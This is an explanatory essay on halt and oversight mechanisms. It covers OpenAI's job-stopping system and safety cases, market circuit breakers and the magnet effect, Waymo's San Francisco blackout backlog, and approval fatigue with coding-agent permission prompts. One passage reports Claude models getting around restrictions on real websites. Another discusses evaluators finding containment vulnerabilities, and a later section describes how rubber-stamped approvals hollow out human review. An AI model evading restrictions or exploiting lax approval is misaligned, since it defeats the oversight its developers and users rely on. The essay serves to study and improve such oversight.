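OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a central system for stopping the company's research jobs, which it says halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That speed would have made little difference in September if most of the two and a half hours was spent deciding whether to intervene. Stopping a job automatically unless someone clears the alert by a deadline would help more, but it would also interrupt more harmless work.

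If Control Room itself goes down, the models' output stops. According to 日本時事新聞, the 35 seconds come from temporarily storing the result of a check on whether a job still has permission to run. Jobs therefore need continuing permission, whereas pilots had to keep counteracting MCAS. The infrastructure that runs the models carries out the halt, so researchers do not each have to write a stop function into their programs.

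Continuing permission suits AI training because a training run, unlike an aircraft in flight, can usually be stopped safely, although stopping costs money and time. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which is a reason to expect pressure on whoever decides when work may resume.

### Restarting in stages

OpenAI's smaller training runs are a way to restart without risking everything at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a repair is incomplete, and that a full restart would then cause a loss of 100. Restarting fully right away has an expected loss of 20. If the repair is incomplete, a small trial might cause a loss of 5 but reveal the problem 80% of the time. Running the trial first reduces the expected loss to 0.2 × (5 + 0.2 × 100), or 5.

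This depends on the trial resembling the real thing. If the trial reveals the problem only 20% of the time, the expected loss is 17, and the trial does little except add a delay. This is a real concern with AI because a large run can produce behaviour that never appears in a small one. OpenAI has also used much larger setups in research than ordinary users get, such as 10,000 agents working on one mathematical problem.

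During the September pause, OpenAI proposed a more demanding rule. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star". Anyone who wanted to continue a run would bear the burden of proof, even when no alarm had gone off.

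Anthropic imposed a narrower halt after its Claude models acted on real websites in ways nobody intended, usually by getting around a restriction when they should have stopped. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that the company judged the effects to be minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The evaluations could continue without it, so there is less pressure to end this halt than one that stops all training. However, a model tested only on imitation websites may behave differently on real ones, so the longer the suspension lasts, the less Anthropic can learn from its evaluations about the behaviour that led to it.

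At both companies, people who work for the organisation that pays for the delay decide when to restart. At OpenAI, an internal safety group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outsiders can find problems that insiders miss. Three weeks after training resumed, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL. This suggests that outside testers should examine the containment before a restart, when their findings can still delay it. It doesn't prove that this restart was premature, because another layer of protection might have contained any escape.

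## How a known halt threshold changes behaviour before it is reached

A stock market may fall faster when traders know that the exchange will halt trading at a 5% loss. Those who fear getting stuck can sell before the market reaches the limit, which pushes prices towards it and makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. It doesn't arise when a company grounds its drones at a wind speed of 40 km/h, because the wind doesn't react to the limit.

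*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) traces the idea of a magnet effect to the late 1980s and names Subrahmanyam's 1994 model as an early formal version. An investor with many shares to sell would normally spread the sales over time, but will sell sooner if a halt looks likely. Suppose selling everything at once costs $1,000 more than selling gradually, and being caught by a halt would cost $5,000. The investor should then sell everything at once if the chance of a halt exceeds 20%. Each investor who does so raises that chance for those still waiting.

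### China's four-day circuit breaker

The CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, lost 45% between June and August 2015. China's securities regulator responded with a market-wide circuit breaker, which took effect in January 2016. A 5% move in the index from the previous day's close halted all trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the rest of the day.

The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January. Jian, Zhu and colleagues give the time of each halt to the minute in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. The reopening times follow from the 15-minute pause.

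| Event | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading halts | 13:12 | 9:42 |
| Trading resumes | 13:27 | 9:57 |
| Index down 7%, market closes | 13:33 | 9:58 |

On 4 January, the market therefore closed between six and seven minutes after it reopened. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) rounds this to seven. The "about two minutes" in Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) is too short.

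On 7 January, it took only about a minute, as the German broadcaster DW also reported. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) reports 13 minutes of trading that day, Sheffield's *China stock market Q&A* (2016) reports 14, and other accounts mention a half-hour session. These figures are compatible because the market opened at 9:30 and closed 28 minutes later, including a 15-minute halt. The authorities announced that evening that they were suspending the rule.

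Bloomberg reported that trading volume reached its highest level of the day after the market reopened on 4 January, as investors tried to sell before the market hit the 7% threshold. But William Wong, a head of sales trading, told Bloomberg that investors "rushed to the door" because they worried about further losses, which would be a reason to sell whether or not a halt was coming.

The speed of the falls is not conclusive either. If the index moved at random, by about 6% over a very volatile four-hour session, the chance of it losing two more points within a given six minutes would be about 3.5%. But news and orders keep arriving during a halt, so the first prices afterwards may also reflect 15 minutes of delayed selling. Over the combined 21 minutes, the chance is 26%. Delayed selling could explain much of the one-minute fall on 7 January. It fits the six-minute fall on 4 January less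 well, because delayed orders should have moved the price almost at once.

### Why investors might sell early without panicking

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows that a magnet effect can arise even if nobody panics. An earlier version by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) sets out the basic model. It has one stock, which makes a single payment at the end of the day, and two groups of investors. Everyone sees the same news about the payment, but the groups disagree about how it will grow, so one group values the stock more highly. The market has no other flaws, such as private information, that a halt might correct.

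Without a circuit breaker, the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra stock. The price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. The optimists can borrow safely because they can sell stock to reduce their debt whenever the price falls.

If the market closes for the rest of the day, they can no longer do this. A very low final payment could then wipe out anyone who still has debts, and investors in the model will not accept any risk of losing everything. The optimists therefore have to pay off their debts by the time the market closes, which they do by selling stock to the pessimists. The pessimists will hold the extra stock only if it is cheap enough by their own valuation, so the price at closure depends entirely on them, even if they own very little of the total wealth.

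The optimists anticipate this and start selling as the price approaches the threshold. Bad news then lowers the price both directly and by bringing the closure nearer, which prompts more selling. This makes the price more volatile near the threshold.

For example, suppose the optimists value the stock at 100 and own 90% of the wealth, while the pessimists value it at 97. The price starts at about 99.7, and the market will close if it falls 7%, to 92.7. Without the circuit breaker, both valuations would have to fall 7% for the price to get there. With it, the market closes when the pessimists' valuation reaches 92.7, which takes a fall of only 4.4%. If valuations move at random by about 3% a day, the chance of hitting the threshold that day rises from about 2% to 14%. (This simple version holds the opening price and each group's share of wealth fixed. In the full model, both change.)

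If the pessimists owned half the wealth, the price would start at about 98.5, and valuations would have to fall 5.6% to close the market. The circuit breaker adds more volatility when pessimists own less of the wealth, because the price starts further from their valuation. Chen and colleagues also find a stronger effect early in the day, when a closure would last longer.

The circuit breaker also has benefits in the model. A tighter threshold makes very large price swings within a day less likely, which could prevent some forced sales by investors whose lenders check prices during the day. The 2017 version concludes that circuit breakers reduce welfare because they stop investors from sharing risk. But according to the later version's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a circuit breaker can help if much of the trading is irrational speculation.

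The model depends on investors having debts and on the market staying closed for the rest of the day. It therefore applies better to China's 7% threshold than to a 15-minute pause, and the effect should be weak where few investors borrow. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that the researchers tested the model on US stock index futures from 2013 to 2020 and found broadly similar patterns.

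### Evidence from Chinese prices

Jian and colleagues looked for a magnet effect in the minutes before China's 5% halts, using prices of stock index futures. As the index approached the threshold, prices were no more likely to fall in the next minute and ordinary volatility did not rise, but sudden price jumps became more common. For each percentage point the index moved closer to the threshold, the chance of a jump in the next minute rose by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 1.6%. Trading volume also rose while the supply of orders to trade against stayed about the same, as one would expect if traders were hurrying.

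To check whether any steep fall would have the same effect, the researchers examined five trading days in June 2015, when China had no circuit breaker but the index twice fell by more than 5%. They found no statistically significant link between jumps and the distance to an imaginary threshold.

This is decent but limited evidence for a magnet effect. The main 2016 analysis contains only ten jumps, and the statistical model has 15 explanatory variables. The June estimate is in the same direction and nearly half as large, so the two periods may differ less than the significance tests suggest. The study also excludes everything after the 5% halts, so its results don't explain the rush to 7%.

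Another analysis did look between the two thresholds and found no magnet effect. In minute-by-minute data from 2015, the index showed no significant tendency to continue towards 7% once it had moved 5%. But there was no circuit breaker in 2015, so nobody could have been selling to avoid one. The result shows that large falls don't normally speed up after 5%, which makes the falls of January 2016 look more unusual.

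The same analysis found that the index had moved more than 5% for less than 3% of trading time in 2015, and concluded that the thresholds were not too easy to reach. China's exchanges had used data from that year to design the circuit breaker. Chen and colleagues warn against basing a threshold on prices from before it existed. If the threshold changes how people trade, those prices will make halts look rarer than they will be, and regulators may set it too tight.

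### American thresholds and the halts of March 2020

The United States had already had trouble with closely spaced thresholds. On 27 October 1997, a 350-point fall in the Dow Jones index halted trading for 30 minutes. Trading resumed at 3:06 pm, and 24 minutes later the fall reached the second threshold of 550 points, which closed the market for the day. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the consensus afterwards was that both thresholds were too low. Many also believed that the small gap between them, and the prospect of an early closure, might have added to the selling.

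In 1998, US exchanges raised the thresholds for halting trading to market declines of 10%, 20% and 30%. In May 2010, the market fell about 9% within minutes without triggering a halt, so the exchanges later lowered the thresholds.

| | US, October 1997 | China, January 2016 | US, rules adopted in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First halt | 4.5% fall, 30 minutes | 5% move, 15 minutes | 7% fall, 15 minutes |
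| Second halt | About 7% fall, rest of day | 7% move, rest of day | 13% fall, 15 minutes |
| Third halt | None | None | 20% fall, rest of day |
| Distance from first halt to full closure | About 2.6 points | 2 points | 13 points |

Under the 2012 rules, the first two halts can each happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 pm onwards.

When halt thresholds are close together, a second halt is likely even if traders ignore the thresholds. If the same random index, moving about 6% a day, reopened after the first halt with three and a half hours of trading left, it would hit a threshold two points lower about 72% of the time, one six points lower 29% of the time, and one 13 points lower only 2% of the time. In China, investors could therefore normally expect a second halt after a first one on a very volatile day, and they had good reason to prepare for it.

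The US rules had their first real test when the pandemic hit the markets in March 2020. On four days that month, the S&P 500 index fell 7% and triggered a trading halt.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

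The Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market and that the evidence did not support a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. Its members were representatives of the stock exchanges and of FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, and advisers from six financial firms. The index kept falling after each halt but stopped short of 13%, which suggests that neither threshold determined where it settled. On 11 March, it fell 6.1% and turned back before reaching 7%. In 2016, an advisory panel had suggested returning the first threshold to 10% because of what had happened in China, but the Working Group saw no need to do so.

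Most of these halts are a poor test, though, because traders had little time to react to the approaching threshold. Three came within six minutes of the 9:30 opening, after bad overnight news had pushed futures down to their own 5% limit. On 16 March, the halt came one second after the opening, before most stocks in the index had completed their opening auction. Only the 18 March halt followed a gradual decline, which lasted about two hours. The Working Group was also reviewing rules that the exchanges and FINRA had themselves adopted.

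WFE, the international federation of exchanges, provides more direct evidence from individual trades and quotes. It found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts rather than rush to sell. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but that investors also bought more of the stocks that had fallen furthest. It concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market.

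These results don't contradict the model much, because a US trader who failed to sell before the 7% threshold had to wait only 15 minutes, and the next threshold would have added another 15. In China, the second threshold locked investors in until the next day. The closest American equivalent is the 20% threshold, but the Working Group lacked the data to draw a conclusion about it. The evidence so far suggests that short halts with widely spaced thresholds prompt little or no early selling, but that a nearby threshold for a full-day closure probably does prompt it.

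### Where else the effect can arise

A magnet effect can occur only if people or programs can see the trigger coming and act before it. The halt must also be worse for them than acting early, and their early actions must push the system towards the trigger.

The same thing could happen with software agents. Suppose a company pauses all its coding agents as soon as 100 jobs are waiting for a shared test server. At 90 jobs, engineers who don't want to get stuck start submitting work early. If each extra job prompts 0.6 more on average, a burst of four jobs grows to 4/(1 − 0.6), or ten, which triggers the pause. If each prompts only 0.3 more, the same burst adds about six jobs and the agents keep running. The agents could cause the same problem without any human involvement if their training had rewarded them for finishing tasks quickly and they could see the queue length.

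Many halts lack one of these conditions. A motor doesn't heat up faster because it is near its temperature limit, and Knight Capital's faulty router could not have sent orders faster as it neared a position limit, because its code did not take such a limit into account. Grounding drones in high wind is a mixed case. Dispatchers who see gusts approaching 40 km/h may hurry to launch their remaining deliveries. Their rush doesn't strengthen the wind, so it isn't a magnet effect, but it puts more drones in the air when the order to land arrives.

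If the threshold is hidden, people who know that one exists may start rushing even earlier. It is usually better to make the halt less disruptive for those it affects. The company could let engineers keep their place in the queue during a pause, so that they would gain nothing by submitting early. Sifat and Mohamad describe a similar proposal by the economist Madhavan, in which a stressed stock market would switch to periodic auctions instead of closing, so that investors could still sell, but less often.

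Old logs alone are not enough to predict how often a new halt will trigger if people can change their behaviour in response to it. Replaying last year's wind data gives a fair estimate of how often the drones will stop, but last year's job queue is a poor guide because nobody had a reason to hurry then. A trial with a short pause would show how people respond before the company introduces a longer one.

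## When requests for human help exceed the people who can answer

A blackout, a storm or a network failure can affect all the machines a team supervises at once. If each machine then stops and asks for help, operators who coped easily the day before can fall far behind. Unlike the overload that traders and engineers can cause by rushing to act before a halt they see coming, this kind doesn't depend on anticipation.

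Robotaxi companies call this help remote assistance. When one of Waymo's driverless cars needs help deciding how to proceed, it sends a request to a remote agent, who studies the scene and replies. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the agents neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously, and a car can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. This ratio works only if few vehicles need help at the same time.

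### Why average demand is a poor guide

In an invented example, a company runs 1,000 vehicles, each vehicle asks for help once every two hours, and each answer takes one minute. The fleet sends about 8.3 requests a minute, so about 8 operators are busy on average. If the vehicles run into trouble independently of each other, more than 17 operators are needed only about 0.25% of the time. On that assumption, 30 operators on duty would be more than enough.

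Then the power fails across the city, and each vehicle requests help every ten minutes instead. The fleet now needs 100 operators. With 30 on duty, the backlog at first grows by 70 requests a minute. Nearly 450 vehicles are stopped after ten minutes and about 665 after half an hour. The growth slows because waiting vehicles don't send new requests, and it ends when 700 vehicles are stopped and the other 300 send only as many requests as the operators can answer. By then, a vehicle waits about 23 minutes for a one-minute answer.

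A company that staffs for ordinary days will have fewer operators per vehicle as its fleet grows, which leaves it more exposed to an event like the blackout. Independent requests even out better across a larger fleet, so 110 operators would cover an ordinary day for 10,000 vehicles as reliably as 17 did for 1,000. That is 11 operators per 1,000 vehicles instead of 17, but the blackout would still require 100 per 1,000.

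### Backlogs that outlast their cause

Stopped vehicles also block other vehicles, which may then need help. Suppose every 100 stopped vehicles cause each moving vehicle to send one extra request every 50 minutes. The power has returned, so each vehicle again has one difficulty of its own every two hours, and 30 operators are still on duty.

| Vehicles stopped | New requests per minute | Answers per minute | Backlog |
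|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26 | 30 | Shrinks |
| 200 | 39 | 30 | Grows |
| 500 | 54 | 30 | Grows |
| 800 | 34 | 30 | Grows |
| 900 | 19 | 30 | Shrinks |

If fewer than about 130 vehicles are stopped when the power returns, the operators clear the backlog. If more are stopped, the backlog grows until about 830 vehicles are stuck, even with the power back on. To clear it however many vehicles are stopped, the company would need 55 operators, more than six times the average number needed on an ordinary day. With fewer, the company has to take vehicles off the road or free the ones blocking others.

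In a real city, the strength of this feedback depends on where the vehicles stop. One car waiting in a narrow street can cause several further requests, while ten cars waiting in a car park cause none.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote human agent to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. These checks are a form of approval prompt, and prompts from coding agents put a similar strain on a single user's attention. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment and they had worked well in smaller outages.

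The following times come from Waymo's 2026 filing to the state regulator and the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | First dark signals |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 15:00 | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
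| 17:00 | Confirmation requests begin to rise well above their usual level |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking the way to another fire |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 18:00–20:00 | Reports of trouble with driverless cars reach their peak |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of the cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as vehicles. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage.

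The number of stops is an uncertain measure of the harm. Waymo points out that it includes ordinary traffic delays and that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way, but the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026) notes that it leaves out stops shorter than two minutes, which can also cause jams when the lights are out. SFMTA found 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, up from six on the previous Saturday. Seven of them mentioned blocked public transport. The agency believes its staff were too busy to record many others, but accepts that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

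The 7,000 crossings would not have overwhelmed Waymo's agents if the crossings had been spread evenly between noon and 11 pm. Even if each had needed a one-minute answer, they would have kept about 11 agents busy. Waymo had about 70 on duty two months later, although those served every city. The requests must therefore have been heavily concentrated in the evening, or the answers must have taken much longer than a minute, or Waymo must have handled the queue badly.

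Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, raises the last possibility but calls it speculation. Smith has seen robotaxi companies whose systems sort and assign requests poorly when there are too many to answer, which can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would. Smith also noticed some robotaxis blocking others. Clearing that gridlock may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's software treats each car as independent.

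Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that other experts first suspected the cars had lost their cellular connection. In its later accounts, Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and doesn't mention a lost connection.

### Why the pause came late

Philip Koopman, a robotaxi safety expert and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. According to Waymo, it did so about 55 minutes later. In the invented example, a backlog stops nearly half the fleet within ten minutes.

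According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's managers told a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026 that the delay happened because the utility had been too optimistic about when power would return and because Waymo's protocol was to let riders finish their trips. That protocol is sensible for one car with a passenger on board, but less so when each car that continues its trip may stop in front of an ambulance.

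Cars were still on the streets after the service was suspended. Reports to the city peaked after 6 pm, probably in part because cars heading to a depot or parking place still had to cross dark intersections. Suspending service can lengthen the queue of help requests before shortening it, so it works best when the queue is still short.

The city had trouble reaching Waymo as well. Emergency dispatchers called its hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to leave the streets. SFMTA describes a similar problem in June 2025, when five calls to the hotline took 38 minutes and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

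### What Waymo changed and what it kept confidential

Waymo apologised at the hearing. By then it had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars ask for help less often. It also said it had adjusted its driving software, increased training for hotline staff and created a triage system for operational problems. Waymo and the city agreed that first responders should not have to move stalled cars so often.

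Waymo was less willing to provide figures. In January it told the state regulator that the number of stalled cars and the timeline were trade secrets, as Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released some of this information three weeks later. At the March hearing it still declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, what its ratio of remote operators to operating vehicles was, or when it would add capacity. That ratio can't be calculated from the 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles it had already disclosed, because those are worldwide totals and not every vehicle is on the road at once. The Taxi Workers Alliance adds that Waymo has not disclosed how many confirmation requests the cars made or how long the answers took.

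Other companies are no more open. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven developers of autonomous vehicles how often remote workers help their vehicles, and all refused to answer. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether a company has enough staff even for an ordinary day.

Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that needed attention in the current rulemaking, and that its cars had handled the vast majority of situations correctly. It also opposed a fixed standard for how quickly customer support must answer passengers, because staffing needs change as fleets grow and cars improve. The city asked for mandatory emergency plans that scale with fleet size, are developed with local agencies and are tested in joint exercises. The Taxi Workers Alliance wanted a limit on the number of robotaxis, which compete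 with its members.

The city has the stronger case on planning. Waymo's confirmation checks worked in small outages and failed in a large one, so a good record with a smaller fleet is weak evidence of how a larger one will perform. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, both favour extra permit requirements above a certain fleet size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. The CPUC has not gone that far. Its proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026), published in September, covers matters such as permits, exemptions and airports, and the proceeding remains open.

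### Other failures in 2026

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). The trouble began at 8:57 pm, and Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city (Caixin Global, 2026). Some cars stopped on elevated roads and trapped their passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026).

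*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) cites Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, who thought the most likely cause of the outage was a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central systems. If Zhu is right, extra remote staff would not have got the cars moving, because the cars could not have reached them. More people answering the phone would still have helped, since one passenger stuck on a ring road tried customer service repeatedly and got no answer.

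Waymo's cars had trouble in San Francisco twice more. Dozens got stuck in traffic after the fireworks on 4 July, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that some ran out of charge and blocked the road. In November the company paused its service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused jams, according to Campbell (2026) in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

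It isn't clear that a shortage of remote agents contributed to either incident. But neither marking a region as blacked out nor an alert that counts questions about dark signals would have prevented them. The SEC criticised Knight Capital for guarding only against exact repeats of its past failures, and a robotaxi company could easily make the same mistake. An alert that responds to any sudden rise in stopped cars, whatever the reason, would cover more cases.

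### Fewer questions, in a better order

In a recognised emergency, one piece of information can resolve thousands of requests for help. In the invented example, if knowing about the blackout let the vehicles handle 80% of their difficulties unaided, the number of operators needed would fall from 100 to 20, and the 30 on duty would be enough.

The drawback is that vehicles then cross more intersections without a human check. The Taxi Workers Alliance cites online reports that some Waymo cars drove through dark intersections without stopping during the blackout. This evidence is weak, but the risk is plausible. Whether a check is worthwhile depends partly on how long the answer takes. If a check prevents as much harm, on average, as five minutes of blocked traffic would cause, a vehicle should ask when the answer takes one minute but not when it takes 23. In the second case, it may be able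 to turn onto another street or park before the intersection instead of crossing unchecked.

Hurrying the agents could make their answers worse. According to Markey's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The companies all told the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

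Operators can shorten the most harmful delays by answering urgent requests first, with little effect on the rest. Suppose 700 vehicles are waiting, operators answer 30 requests a minute, and 35 of the vehicles are blocking an emergency route or other robotaxis. If operators take requests in order of arrival, a vehicle that has just joined the queue waits about 23 minutes, however urgent its case is. If they take the 35 urgent requests first, they finish them in just over a minute, and the other vehicles wait at most about a minute longer.

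The company has to know which requests are urgent. A request from the car at the front of a line of five matters more than requests from the four behind it, and software that tracks the whole fleet could detect the line. A dispatcher is more likely to know that an ambulance needs a certain street, so the hotline needs its own staff who can move a car's request to the front of the queue. California law has required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds since 1 July 2026, according to a California Legislature analysis.

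### How many people to keep in reserve

An early draft of SB 1246, a California bill on remote operations, would have required one remote worker for every three vehicles. Another California Legislature analysis describes a draft that required one for every five. A fleet of 1,000 would have needed 333 operators under the first ratio and 200 under the second. Either number would have been enough for the hypothetical blackout, but only 8 operators would have had work on an ordinary day. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* calls the bill's mandates arbitrary.

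A fixed ratio also gives companies little reason to reduce how often their vehicles need help. It would make more sense to require each company to show that it can handle a surge of a given size, using whatever mix of staff and software it prefers. A version of the bill summarised by CalMatters moves towards this by requiring enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions. The bill became law in September 2026, and GovBuddy (2026) reports that operators must give regulators data on staffing and response times, which are among the figures Waymo declined to disclose.

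Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the March hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to expand its workforce quickly in an emergency. On-call staff cost less than staff who wait idle on shift, but they have to arrive early. In the example, people who need half an hour to start work would begin when the backlog was already close to its peak, so they would be more useful for retrieving cars and answering the hotline than for preventing the jam.

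A fleet with a person in every car can't run short of operators in this way. Tesla (2026) told the regulator that its San Francisco cars, in which human drivers supervise a driver-assistance system, completed all their rides on the day of the blackout. But putting a driver in every car gives up most of the saving that makes robotaxis attractive.

### Stopping a whole fleet safely

One car that stops in a traffic lane to wait for advice is a nuisance, but hundreds doing so at once can block roads that ambulances need. Designers therefore have to judge a fallback state by what happens when much of the fleet enters it at the same time.

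Smith argues that the engineering standard for driving automation should set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. A Level 4 vehicle should reach a safe state without human help. In Smith's view, a vehicle arguably belongs at Level 3 if it stops in an active lane where a human driver would not and waits for a remote agent to reply.

Several companies told Markey's office that their vehicles typically pull off the road if they can't communicate with remote staff in time. On 20 December, most of Waymo's waiting cars probably still had a connection but had not received an answer. A rule triggered only by a lost connection would not apply to them. A deadline would cover both lost connections and unanswered requests. If no answer arrived within, say, two minutes, the vehicle would leave the traffic lane at the next safe opportunity.

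The cars still need somewhere to go. At six metres each, 700 vehicles would need more than four kilometres of free kerb, and they might block each other while looking for it. The company could assign parking places centrally, starting before the queue is long. It also needs a way to move cars that are still stuck. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some of Waymo's staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but that by February 2026 they had done so only in training. First responders can drive a Waymo car away manually. Newer robotaxis without a steering wheel or pedals may need a tow truck, which could prolong the blockage.

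Testing one car at a time would reveal few of these problems. Koopman has suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills with city officials. Two months before the blackout, law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author had proposed that regulators require companies to join emergency simulations, according to Smart Cities Dive. A useful drill would stop a large part of the fleet at once, leave some requests for help unanswered, and measure how long an ambulance takes to get through.

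## Why frequent approval prompts stop working as review

When requests outnumber Waymo's remote agents, the cars have to wait. But a programmer supervising a coding agent can clear a backlog quickly by approving every request without reading it. The work continues, and the log records a human approval for every step, even though nobody read the requests.

### What the user sees

A coding agent fixing a bug may search the project's files, edit two of them, run the tests and download a missing package. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that change files, use the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The user can approve the action, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask again about similar ones.

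Many prompts give the user little to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to the damage in 31 of the reports, and automatic approval contributed in 80.

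Reading every prompt also takes a lot of time. If one prompt in 1,000 is for a harmful command and each takes 15 seconds to read, the user spends just over four hours reading for every harmful command. That is too long if the command would destroy an hour of work, but worthwhile if it would delete a customer database.

The user can't tell whether a prompt is harmless without reading it, and after hundreds of harmless ones, they have learned that "yes" is nearly always the right answer. The resulting loss of attention is called approval fatigue. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

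### What approval rates show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

The 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, someone who reads them all will approve about 99%. Plans are an imperfect comparison because they come up less often and explain more, and a user may reject a safe plan to get a different approach. But the 39% does show that users push back when they have something to judge.

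Users' settings are stronger evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were very broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips almost all permission checks and so shows almost no prompts.

Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as reading passwords or running destructive commands. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely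 to approve actions this way than those who hadn't (70% against 43%). This may be because heavy users both hear about more problems and approve more actions, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. However, developers who inspected code changes line by line were more careful with four of the seven types.

Attention may also fade in slower kinds of review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation because the reviewers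 approved more and commented less. However, the agents may have improved during the study, and better code also needs fewer comments.

### One dangerous command per session

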